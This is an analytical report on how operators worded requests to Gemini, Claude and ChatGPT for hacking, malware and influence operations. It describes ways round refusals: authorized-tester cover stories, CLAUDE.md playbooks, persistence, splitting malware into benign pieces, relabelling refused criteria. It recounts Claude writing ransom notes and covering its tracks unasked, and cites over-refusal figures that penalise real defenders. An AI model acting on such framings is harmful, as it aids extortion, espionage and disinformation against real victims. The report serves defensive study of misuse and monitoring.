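Google disabled the accounts and other assets it connected to these operators. After the contest case, it said it had also strengthened its classifiers and Gemini so that the model could refuse similar requests. It described its response to the Iranian operators who posed as students in nearly the same way, along with its response to several groups that reportedly used no cover story. It didn't publish refusal rates for hackers or real contestants from before and after the changes. Outsiders therefore can't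 tell whether Gemini became more skeptical of contest stories or stricter about hacking questions in general.

The expert personas in the 2026 reports show that operators still thought a pretext was worth trying. This may be because pretexts still worked, or because typing an extra sentence takes almost no effort.

By May 2026, Google was also suggesting that AI companies analyze the network infrastructure behind account relays, a defense that doesn't depend on how requests are worded. Some Chinese groups were using tools that register premium accounts automatically or combine accounts from several AI companies behind one relay. An operator with such a setup could get a refusal on one account and tell the contest story on another, and the two conversations would seem to come from different people. Analyzing the infrastructure could help companies connect the accounts even when each request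 looks innocent.

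## Break-ins run through Claude under a claim of authorized testing

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Claiming to be one therefore gives someone an excuse for attacking a real company's network, which claiming to be a student or a contest player would not. Hackers gave versions of this excuse to Claude, working as a coding agent, in two campaigns in 2025 and in a later attack on Mexican government agencies. An agent can act for hours between human messages, partly on text from files and other software, so the text that leads it to carry out an attack may not be in anything the operator typed that day.

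### August 2025: a support contract in a file

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money to keep it private. Anthropic calls the case GTG-2002 (GTG, or "Generative Threat Group," is its label for people it has seen abusing AI). The campaign may have affected 17 or more organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more.

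The operator put standing instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session. The file contained a cover story about testing network security under official support contracts, along with attack methods and rules for choosing targets. Anthropic published a simulated version, with bracketed descriptions in place of the operator's words. In this version, the claim to be an authorized tester comes near the top, next to a request to communicate in Russian, and the attack methods follow.

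A support contract gives rather vague permission. A firm that maintains a client's network has reason to log in and look around, but it would need a separate agreement to attack the network. The claim of authorized testing also explained only part of the work. A tester might collect passwords but has no use for ransom notes, which Claude also wrote after analyzing stolen financial records to work out how much to demand.

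Anthropic also simulated Claude Code's summaries of its own sessions. In one, the user's requests include turning access into money. In another, the main task is a "security assessment" of a government financial institution, and the ultimate goal is extortion. If these simulations are faithful, Claude had both the cover story and the real purpose in its context and kept working. The simulations don't show whether Claude would have refused without the file.

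Anthropic describes the file as a guide to the operator's preferences. Claude still decided how to get into networks, what to take and how to frame the demands, so the operator did not have to specify them. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this type of activity.

### November 2025: routine work for a security firm

Three months later, Anthropic disclosed a larger operation, GTG-1002, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

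The operators built a framework in which Claude broke each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to sub-agents, other instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the sub-agents did not see the wider purpose. The framework did the splitting that a person in a chat would have to do themselves, so another instance of Claude presumably wrote many of the requests that the sub-agents received.

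The operators still had to persuade Claude to take part. In its full report, Anthropic says they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. In a shorter web post under the same title, Anthropic (2025) says they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. In both versions, Anthropic says the operators described the work as defensive testing. Making a claim about the user is different from assigning the model a role. The operators may have done both, but Anthropic published no prompt that would show which wording they used.

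Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a database, with five to twenty minutes of human attention. Many of the human messages in such a campaign may have been little more than approvals.

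Anthropic is the only source for these figures. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it included no technical traces for outsiders to check. Anthropic also corrected its web post the next day, which had given the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

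The cover story worked until the group had done so much, for so long, that it set off Anthropic's detection systems. The company does not say that any single request looked suspicious.

### Mexico: a refusal, then a cheat sheet

The attack on Mexico provides better evidence of how misusers word their requests, because the operator left records on exposed servers and outside researchers read them. Check Point Research counted nine government agencies compromised between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The startup Gambit Security found the conversations with Claude, and Claims Journal (2026) reported on them.

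The operator wrote in Spanish, asked Claude to act as an elite hacker and said the work was for a bug bounty, a reward organizations offer outsiders for finding security flaws. Claude objected when the operator told it to erase logs and the record of its commands. It called such instructions "red flags" and pointed out that real bounty hunters have to document what they do.

The operator then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which Check Point Research describes as a long penetration-testing cheat sheet pasted into CLAUDE.md. Later sessions loaded it automatically, so the operator did not have to persuade Claude again. After one successful break-in, Claude took steps to cover its tracks without being asked, although it had objected earlier when the operator openly asked for something very similar.

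Many honest testers keep cheat sheets. The text that changed Claude's behavior may have contained no false statement, which would make it harder to recognize than a lie about a bounty.

Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* gives a slightly different account. In the conversations its researchers read, the operator claimed to be running an authorized red-team exercise. Claude often refused when a prompt named a government body as the target, but the same framing worked after repeated attempts. The accounts could describe different weeks of one campaign. They leave it unclear whether the file or persistence mattered more, and a test that stopped at the first refusal would not have detected the effect of either.

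Over 34 sessions, 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt. This operator was more hands-on than GTG-1002's, and Trend Micro saw them interrupt the agent whenever it went in the wrong direction.

OpenAI said its models had refused the operator's attempts to break its rules, but Check Point Research reports that GPT-4.1 analyzed data from the hacked servers. Both could be true if the analysis looked like ordinary data processing.

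### September 2026: skills, broad goals and stolen keys

Anthropic found that AI had carried out or coordinated the attack itself in most of the hacking cases in its September 2026 report. Three of these cases show that a human may need to type very little.

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation whose human operator mainly edited saved skills, went after more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. The operator's changes to its instructions would mostly have appeared as edits to a skill rather than as messages to Claude. A person still made each targeting decision.

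The operators in GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, gave Claude general goals, such as using a login credential for some organization or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. Claude then examined the systems, wrote and ran scripts, and continued until the task was done. Anthropic thinks the operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. In one theft, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours.

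A goal that broad contains no technical language that a model might flag. A legitimate administrator might also give an agent a credential and ask it to fetch some data. The difference is that this credential is stolen, and the operator has no reason to say so.

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model and bill the key's owner. The hacktivist searched for accidentally exposed keys, then rotated among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own.

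Anthropic explains that hackers can resell a stolen key, or use it so that its owner is billed for the computing and appears to be behind the attack. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The hackers stole the keys from customers' systems and did not break into Anthropic's.

A stolen key makes an account's behavior over time a less reliable basis for judging it, because the record mixes the misuser's requests with those of a paying customer who has an honest history.

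Anthropic's accounts of these three operations mention no claim of authorized testing. The operators may have made one that Anthropic didn't report, or they may not have needed one.

### What counts as the request

In a chat, the request is the latest message, read with the conversation before it. An agent also acts on standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, tool output and tasks from other agents. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group in the same report, saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so it could resume a campaign without having to explain anything in the first message of a new session.

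The human turns from GTG-1002, collected on their own, would be mostly approvals, and the sub-agents' tasks would look like routine technical work. To recognize the attack, a reader would need to see the claim about the security firm, the list of targets and a long stretch of the work together.

The person making the request may not have written the cover story, either. Check Point Research describes EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals can rent. Its built-in prompts tell an open model that it is an "authorized red team security analyst" and have it draft fraudulent emails based on a victim's real correspondence. The customer never sees those prompts, and so could say little about how the requests are phrased.

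Standing instructions help the attacker because the file carries over to a new session, while an earlier refusal does not. But they also put the same text in every session, which gives a classifier many chances to catch it and lets investigators search for it across accounts.

### Should the claim count for anything?

The case for ignoring claims of authorization is that they are easy to make, a model can't check them, and the operators in GTG-2002, GTG-1002 and the Mexican case all made one. Attackers will say they have a contract if that gets them answers they would otherwise be refused.

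Real testers also claim authorization, however, and some models have refused them more often when they do. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 21.8 percent of prompts that mentioned authorization or the competition, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest. Among prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload," the rates were 50.0 and 28.7 percent.

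Students might mention permission mainly when they ask for something risky, which would produce a gap even if the models ignored the claim. To test this, the researchers reworded the refused prompts to remove the claim of permission. On the same set of tasks, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent, which closes most of the gap. Rewording can change more than that one phrase, though, and the researchers counted refusals with an automatic search for typical refusal language. The models are also old. Still, these students would have been better off with a model that ignored the claim.

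How much weight a claim of authorized testing deserves depends on how often honest people make it compared with liars. Nobody has published both rates. Threat reports describe liars, and Campbell and colleagues describe honest students, but the two groups don't come from the same population, so we can't use them to work out the odds that a given claim is true.

A model can also check whether the task fits the claim, as with the contest story told to Gemini. Claude caught the Mexican operator this way, because wanting to delete the logs contradicted the talk of a bug bounty. Ransom notes don't fit a support contract either. But a mismatch isn't proof of misuse, since some red teams hide on purpose to test whether the client's staff notice them. An operator who gets caught can also drop the offending line or move the whole job into a file.

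It seems reasonable, then, for a model to give a self-described tester the same answer it would give anyone else, and to use the claim only to check whether the task makes sense. This works for dual-use questions the model would answer anyway, but it does not help a professional who needs the model to attack a live system, because no wording could show that the system's owner has agreed.

### Verified access

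For that kind of work, AI companies have started to check who their customers are. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who can use their most sensitive abilities.

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) showed the effect a month later with two requests. The first asked for working code to demonstrate a published software flaw. An ordinary GPT-5.5 user got a refusal or a safety warning, while a verified defender got the code. The second asked the model to try the code on a live target. The verified defender's model declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group under tighter checks, did it. Neither prompt mentioned permission; the claim of authorization was attached to the account instead.

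In its warning to ordinary users, OpenAI also suggested that they try rephrasing the request if the flag seemed wrong. Rewording after a refusal is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, since honest users may be following this advice.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work, and individuals can apply with a government ID. The second allows authorized penetration testing and is open only to organizations. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. A small testing firm needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a document from a recent job. The third tier is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those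 applications with the US government.

Every tier still bars requests with stated malicious intent. That rule can only catch people who state it.

Verification establishes who a customer is, but it still relies on the customer's promise that each test is approved. Qualifications don't guarantee good behavior either. One of the students behind GTG-10007 had been an intern at a security company. A hacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic explained in an earlier version of the program's page that it requires data retention partly to detect bad actors among its verified members.

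Attackers also have reason to steal verified accounts. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programs, so its own trusted-access program limits the use of API keys. The two higher tiers don't allow them. The lowest tier allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it won't allow any. Under the seven-day limit, the key that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used for three weeks would have stopped working within a week.

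## Malware requested in small, harmless-looking parts

Identity checks help with requests that look like security work, but someone writing malware can often avoid making such requests by asking for one ordinary piece of code at a time and assembling the program elsewhere. Malware is also what hackers most often want a model's help with. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 560 had used Claude to develop malware.

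### One small improvement per account

In June 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses. The developer used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another.

The malware posed as Crosshair-X, a popular tool that draws a crosshair over a video game. It stole passwords and login cookies from the victim's browser and alerted the developer through Telegram. OpenAI called the operation "ScopeCreep," after the crosshair and the malware's stealth.

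Most of the requests would have looked normal on a programming forum. The developer asked for help with a failing web connection, Telegram's programming interface and moving server software to a sturdier setup. The developer also asked how to make Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, skip certain files. That request was more suspicious, but IT departments do this too when Defender interferes with software they trust.

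OpenAI mentions no refusals in this case, so the developer may have divided the work to stay hidden rather than to get around one. The small requests might not have been a tactic, since honest programmers also fix one thing at a time. The throwaway accounts are much better evidence of concealment.

Those accounts probably also made the developer easier to investigate. A new account has no record of earlier conversations, so the developer had to supply the background again. When the malware crashed, they pasted in the error report and the code, which showed OpenAI their tools and the servers that controlled infected computers. OpenAI credits the discovery to its "scaled cyber abuse detection process," which it does not explain. The company hosting the fake tool took it down. The malware probably reached some real computers, but OpenAI saw no sign that it spread widely.

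### Components after a refusal

The Russian-language operator in OpenAI's October 2025 report asked ChatGPT directly for exploits and for a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, and ChatGPT refused. The operator then asked for what OpenAI calls "building-block code," including code to read logins saved in a browser, monitor the clipboard and upload files through a Telegram bot.

OpenAI says these outputs were not inherently malicious, but some had more innocent uses than others. Many legitimate programs upload files to Telegram, and any clipboard manager has to monitor the clipboard. Reading a browser's protected passwords has fewer innocent uses, though a password manager may need to do it to import a new customer's passwords. OpenAI also lists tools that replace what a person has copied, which thieves commonly use to divert cryptocurrency payments to themselves. Without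 the text of the requests, it is hard to say whether ChatGPT should have refused more of them.

This operator used a small number of accounts and returned to the same code in many conversations. OpenAI took that as a sign of ongoing development rather than occasional testing. This reuse also made the conversations easier to connect than ScopeCreep's, which came from single-use accounts.

A group of Korean-language accounts in the same report divided the work by subject, with each account keeping to one job, such as converting a Chrome browser extension for Safari or setting up a private network on Windows. Many were active during the same short periods, and they may have belonged to one team. Someone who read only one of the accounts would have seen a specialist working on a routine technical problem.

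### Sixteen organizations and nine refusals in ten

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an Iranian operator, GTG-30006, who used free Claude accounts across 16 single-user organizations. An organization here is an administrative unit in Anthropic's system, and one person can have several.

The operator built web pages to infect the devices of people in Iran or steal their passwords. Some pages claimed to offer tools for getting around censorship, and others used an invented Persian-language news brand. The operator designed the pages to deliver malicious content only to visitors with Iranian internet addresses, so a researcher abroad might have found nothing wrong.

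Anthropic says the operator broke projects into "individually benign web-development requests" but does not quote any. The finished pages suggest that some requests covered a login form, a way to detect a visitor's country and a way to forward what the visitor typed. Legitimate sites use similar features. Streaming services check a visitor's country, and a small business may forward its contact form to a group chat. In this case, the form imitated an antivirus company's login page and sent the passwords to the operator through Telegram.

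The same operator used Claude to build SECOMS64, Windows spyware with a keylogger and a screenshot tool. The operator couldn't have got a keylogger by asking only for web development, and Anthropic does not explain how the operator asked for it. The operator may have split that work into harmless-looking parts too, or Claude may have complied with some direct requests.

Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were openly malicious. Anthropic adds that its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the operator split the work into tasks for Claude to carry out in later, smaller sessions.

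The nine-in-ten figure measures how Claude responded when one operator asked openly for something malicious. Anthropic does not say how many requests there were, which could be ten or several hundred, or which Claude models were involved. Someone also had to decide which requests were openly malicious, probably after learning who the operator was, and a looser definition could have changed the rate.

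Splitting the work helped this operator, but we don't know how much because Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments. The comparison is also imperfect, because the operator asked for less in each fragment than in the direct requests. Claude could have applied the same standard to both and still refused the fragments far less often.

The figure also counts requests rather than finished malware. An operator could ask openly ten times, be refused nine times and then get every component through harmless-looking requests. The refusal rate for direct requests would still be 90 percent, even though the operator had everything needed for a working program. Even without splitting up the request, someone who can keep asking may need only one success. GTG-30006 ended up with a substantial set of tools, so the figure does not measure how much of the project Claude prevented.

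Anthropic found a similar gap in its safeguards with GTG-34007, two linked Iranian surveillance units. Claude refused their explicit requests to profile people, but many of their requests for surveillance software got through. One result was a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility while harvesting social media users' identities. A missile-building group in Yemen also split its work across sessions, so the tactic extends beyond malware.

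### Why the parts get through

Splitting a request works because a model can't tell from a useful component how someone will use it. If thousands of honest developers need a login form, a model has no good reason to refuse to write one. The harmful purpose becomes visible only when someone puts a false brand on the form and uses it to steal passwords, and the operator can do both outside the conversation.

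A model usually judges a request using only what is in the current session. If the operator asks for the form on Monday and the forwarding script on Tuesday from another account, the model cannot connect the two requests. An earlier refusal also does not carry over to a new session, as in the Mexican case.

Splitting a request also removes many of the words that lead models to refuse. Campbell and colleagues found that the models they tested refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. Someone who wants a fake login page can ask for a login page and leave out "phishing," but a defender describing an attack can't easily avoid such words. A model that relies on these words may therefore refuse the defender more often than the attacker.

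*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that detecting this kind of misuse requires memory across conversations. Its example comes from OpenAI's reporting on people who sought remote jobs under false identities and, like honest applicants, asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions. The paper calls detection from individual prompts impossible, which is fair when an operator divides the work well, but many don't. A request for code that secretly replaces a copied payment address, for example, would be suspicious in any conversation.

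Some newer defenses still check requests one at a time. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models have real-time safeguards that block prohibited activity, such as ransomware development, in individual requests. Anthropic sends riskier dual-use work through its verification program. A request for a country-specific web page would probably trigger neither.

Their sample probably also underrepresents people who split their requests carefully, because the researchers selected accounts with enough detail to classify the hacking techniques. The median account used 16 techniques. A ScopeCreep account with one conversation about one bug would have given them very little to classify.

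### Asking for new code and fixing old code

Operators can choose how much of a project to reveal when they ask for new code, but to get help with broken code they usually have to show it, often with the error it produced. ScopeCreep's developer revealed far more by asking for this kind of help than a list of requested features would have.

The wording of a debugging request may still reveal less. A person can paste in a program and ask why it crashes, and the question is the same whether the program is a game or a password stealer. As with the messages scammers submitted for translation, most of the evidence is in the pasted material, so a safeguard that examines only the instruction would miss it.

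In the October malware case, OpenAI distinguishes the many prompts that required deep knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging from others that automated routine tasks, such as producing passwords in bulk or applying for jobs. This mixture suggests that the operator used ChatGPT for tedious tasks as well as hard problems.

The Chinese-language accounts in the same report asked ChatGPT to draft and repair code for controlling computers remotely. They also requested small changes, such as renaming functions or hiding pieces of text. Renaming a function is normally harmless, but in a program that gives someone covert control of a computer, it can help the program escape detection. A model has a chance of recognizing this only if it is given the whole program.

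Debugging requests may get through more often than requests for new code because they sound routine, but pasted malware also gives a model more reason to refuse. The published cases don't show which effect is stronger, because none of these reports gives separate refusal rates for the two kinds of request.

### What can reveal the whole project

Investigators can look for details that stay the same from one part to the next. In all three malware cases, the operators connected their tools to Telegram. That means little by itself, because many legitimate programs do the same. But if code from six seemingly unrelated accounts sent data to the same private Telegram bot, the accounts would probably have a common owner.

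Programmers rarely rename every file and function before asking for help, so a distinctive project name may turn up in several accounts and connect their conversations. Requests for code to read saved passwords, then to send files out unnoticed, then to avoid antivirus software also form a worrying sequence, even if each task has some legitimate use.

Other clues come from the accounts, such as temporary email addresses or activity at the same hours. Sometimes the best evidence comes from outside the service. For example, code from the Chinese-language accounts overlapped with malware that security firms had already found. Such a match is convincing, but it is possible only after the malware has reached someone's computer.

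Researchers have tested whether software can make such connections sooner. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of program that monitor conversations for misuse. The first read one session at a time. It caught nearly every hacking task split up within one conversation, but only about a fifth of those spread across accounts. The researchers' alternative grouped similar sessions from different accounts and sent suspicious groups to a language model for review.

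In simulated traffic with 100 ordinary conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 65.8 percent of the hacking campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 1.47 percent of ordinary conversations. The single-session monitor caught 55 percent at the same rate of wrongful refusals. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked even one of its harmful requests, so an attacker could still have obtained other parts.

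Even a 1.47 percent rate of wrongful refusals is high when most users are honest. In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 ordinary ones, about 400 of the ordinary conversations would include a wrongful refusal. On a real service, ordinary conversations probably outnumber harmful ones by much more. The advantage of grouping also shrank as the share of ordinary traffic grew, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who disguise their tasks well can still evade it.

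In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor setups on about 6,200 partly simulated conversations, some with split tasks and some with harmless counterparts. On split tasks, monitors that judged the AI agent's actions would give a harmful conversation a higher suspicion score than a harmless one about 95 percent of the time.

But all the monitors were poor at raising their first alarm at the right time, which Pramod and colleagues define as after the agent's first harmful step and before the attacker achieves the goal. An earlier alarm interrupts work that is still harmless, while a later one may come after the attacker has taken the data. A monitor can therefore be good at identifying harmful conversations in hindsight but not much use for stopping them.

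### The cost to ordinary developers

Each of these clues also fits some honest users. Freelancers keep separate accounts for different clients, and people who care about privacy use temporary email addresses. Many developers start a new conversation for each bug. Unrelated programs can contain the same function names because programmers copied the same open-source code. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that blocking the parts of a split task also turns away ordinary users who need the same help, unless a company can tell which requests come from the same person.

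Security workers are especially at risk of being mistaken for malware developers. Someone investigating a break-in may paste in real malware, including the attacker's server address, and ask what it does. That conversation could contain exactly the same code as the malware developer's own.

Verification helps some of them. The lowest tier of Anthropic's program covers malware analysis, and the company aims to decide on applications within two days. But the free plan doesn't include the program, so students without a paid account can't use it. Anthropic also warns that members may still run into refusals and blocks on permitted work.

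A false alarm can also affect people who never made the suspicious request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that when other companies build products on its specialized cyber models, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access if suspicious activity passes a threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security work. If a business gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organization.

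## Influence operations: batches, templates and requests to sound human

People running influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while concealing who is responsible, tend to ask for finished text in bulk and specify the quantity, length, format and tone. They seldom need to hide a project by requesting it in pieces, as malware developers can, because a single tweet about electricity prices looks harmless whatever its source. It becomes part of an operation when dozens of fake accounts that appear unconnected post similar tweets.

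### Fifty tweets, fifteen headlines

In Kenya, one operator had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50. Anthropic found the account after a tip from OpenAI. The operator decided on the message and gave Claude the topic, talking points and hashtags, and often drafts as well. Claude returned the tweets with character counts, sometimes in a widget that let the operator copy them all at once. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election.

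The operator told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from the public rather than a coordinated campaign. A hacker this open about a deception would probably have been refused, but Anthropic doesn't mention a refusal in this case.

The same person also worked for Kenyan retail brands under a marketing persona and reused the template word for word. In one job, Claude turned a promotional message into tweets that seemed to come from ordinary people, with a link in every fifth post.

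An operator in Bangladesh's Gaibandha District used a program called fake_news_3.py to automate requests to Claude and rotated through 29 accounts. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The stories promoted the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operator wanted to turn them into livestreams for rural supporters with limited literacy.

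Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts. Those minimums are exactly 100 times the contents of one batch, so one template, run about 100 times, could have produced all of it. If so, there is only one request to study for this operator's wording, and Anthropic did not publish it.

The operator described the output as "fake news" that should be "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to understand. Anthropic attributes these remarks to the operator's internal descriptions, so it is unclear whether the template included them. If it did, the operator was plainly asking Claude for disinformation, but otherwise Claude may have received something closer to a request for dramatic headlines.

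The most technical specifications came from a network that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in roughly 20 languages. Its operators asked for each article as JSON, a format that other software can read, with the text in HTML, an exact character limit and three or four internal links. The articles were meant to raise the sites' search rankings. Anyone building a site that publishes automatically might ask for the same things.

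LKM specified the political slant in its instructions to Claude, and the network changed sides depending on who was paying. It had Claude rewrite real journalists' articles with a slant for a particular country's readers, and sometimes rewrite one story with opposite slants for different audiences. It also had Claude add a political angle to stories that had none.

On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Anthropic took this as a sign of coordination, which someone reading only one of the requests could not have seen.

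### Comments in other people's voices

Requests for social media comments need less detail than requests for articles. OpenAI (2025) described a likely Iranian operation that wrote its prompts in Persian and usually generated about a dozen tweets at a time in English or Spanish. Accounts posing as residents of the target countries then posted them on X.

The "Fish Food" accounts in OpenAI's February 2026 report worked in much the same way. They were linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel and other accounts have a large following. In one case, the main user pasted in an article that accused Germany of building up influence in Moldova and asked for a set of comments about it. Three Telegram channels each posted one of the comments with a link to the article, so readers would have seen what looked like three people who had come across the same story.

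On another occasion, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The choice of account probably mattered much more than the wording, so such requests would be hard to rank by the harm they cause.

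The two Chinese-linked campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report had less success, but OpenAI gives more detail about what the operators asked for. In the first, "Data Center Bandwagon," they asked in Simplified Chinese for short English comments blaming data centers for rising electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting about power prices. The accounts that posted this material posed as Americans from various backgrounds and added links to legitimate news stories.

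These operators also gave ChatGPT a lot of clerical work. It extracted usernames, added and removed links, and formatted data for worksheets. They also asked for code that would log in to several social media platforms automatically.

In the second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs," operators often specified the number of comments they wanted, a short character limit and a colloquial tone. They required cartoons to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping and any imagery of China. They also openly told ChatGPT to generate content that would benefit China.

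OpenAI's summary of the data center requests doesn't show whether the operator mentioned fake accounts. The operator might have asked only for a comment in the voice of an American mother, which a novelist or an advertising agency could also want, or might have asked for comments to post from fake American accounts. The resulting text could be identical, but a model would have much better grounds for refusing the second request.

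### Human, local and certain

Many operators also want text that does not sound AI-written. A Russian-speaking operator who produced daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in Bangui, Central African Republic, pushed Claude to drop its usual formatting habits. The user behind "No Bell," a likely Russian operation aimed at African readers, sometimes asked ChatGPT to avoid em dashes and write like a human journalist.

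Other operators disguise the text after generating it. A Ghanaian news site published one of the No Bell articles with the em dashes deleted, which left a garbled sentence. In an Iranian case, OpenAI compared an article generated with ChatGPT with the published version and concluded that the operator had probably rewritten it, possibly to evade detection.

A request to sound human is weak evidence of misuse, because honest people often make it too. Someone drafting a cover letter or a company newsletter with a chatbot may ask for fewer dashes and less stiff prose.

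Requests to hide a source are more informative. A fake outlet called Malaysia Pulse republished articles from Xinhua, Sputnik and other foreign state-aligned media without credit, so that they looked like independent Malaysian reporting. Anthropic found that operators had asked Claude to remove this kind of attribution. An honest editor may cut a credit for space, but a newsroom that republishes another outlet's work normally keeps it. If the prompt includes the original article, the model also has the text that the operator wants removed.

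A source that never appears in the prompt is harder to judge. In an operation that Anthropic linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates, an operator used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech was allowed to mention the UAE. A speechwriter might leave out a country for many reasons, and this omission was deceptive only because the speakers were supposed to be independent witnesses.

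Some operators asked for claims to be stated with more certainty than the evidence supported. In a case tied to Russian state media, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. A reporter who had since found a second source could ask for the same edit, but would probably mention the source. Removing a caveat does more harm than a stylistic edit such as removing an em dash, because it can make readers believe a claim that nobody has checked.

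Some operators also ask models to write as someone else. The data center operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. They asked ChatGPT for messages encouraging a former Chinese police officer who is now a YouTuber to talk about the failures of US policy.

An operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the MEK, impersonated a real activist. The operator had Claude read roughly 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to learn his style, told it in Persian that it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts.

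These false identities are meant to deceive readers, whereas the hackers who gave Gemini and Claude cover stories, such as being a student, were lying to the model. An operator who asks for a comment by a worried mother may be telling the model exactly what they want. Checking the operator's claims about themselves would not help, because the request may not contain any.

Operators can also save such demands as standing instructions, so the day's message can be very short. The MEK-linked group kept shared memory files with banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. The UAE-linked operator had a file that stated the mission to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally" and loaded it in hundreds of sessions.

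### What operators did after a refusal

The operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to manage staff as well as write stories. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent." It also wrote criteria for scoring employees' articles, and the operator used the scores to get recommendations on whom to keep or fire.

When Claude flagged the political weighting in these scores, the operator only had to relabel it in neutral terms to keep the scoring. Anthropic doesn't publish either label, but a criterion for political loyalty could, for example, have been renamed "editorial consistency". An employee who criticized Russia would presumably still have lost points.

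Claude also refused to name real people as militants, which the operator wanted it to do to provoke action by the security forces. The operator then switched to "anonymous-source framing." Anthropic's description doesn't make clear whether the new version still named the people, which someone scoring the model's behavior would need to know. If it did, only the sourcing had changed and the people were in as much danger as before; otherwise, the refusal had removed the most dangerous part of the story.

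Anthropic linked the Malaysian operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to a platform for manipulating elections. The operators used Claude to build tools for targeting voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes toward royalty. They also ran about a thousand fake X accounts. Their dashboard had a setting for the number of artificial views per target, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account.

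The operators also produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused language that explicitly evoked a psychological operation. After such refusals, the operators negotiated milder wording and kept building toward the same capability.

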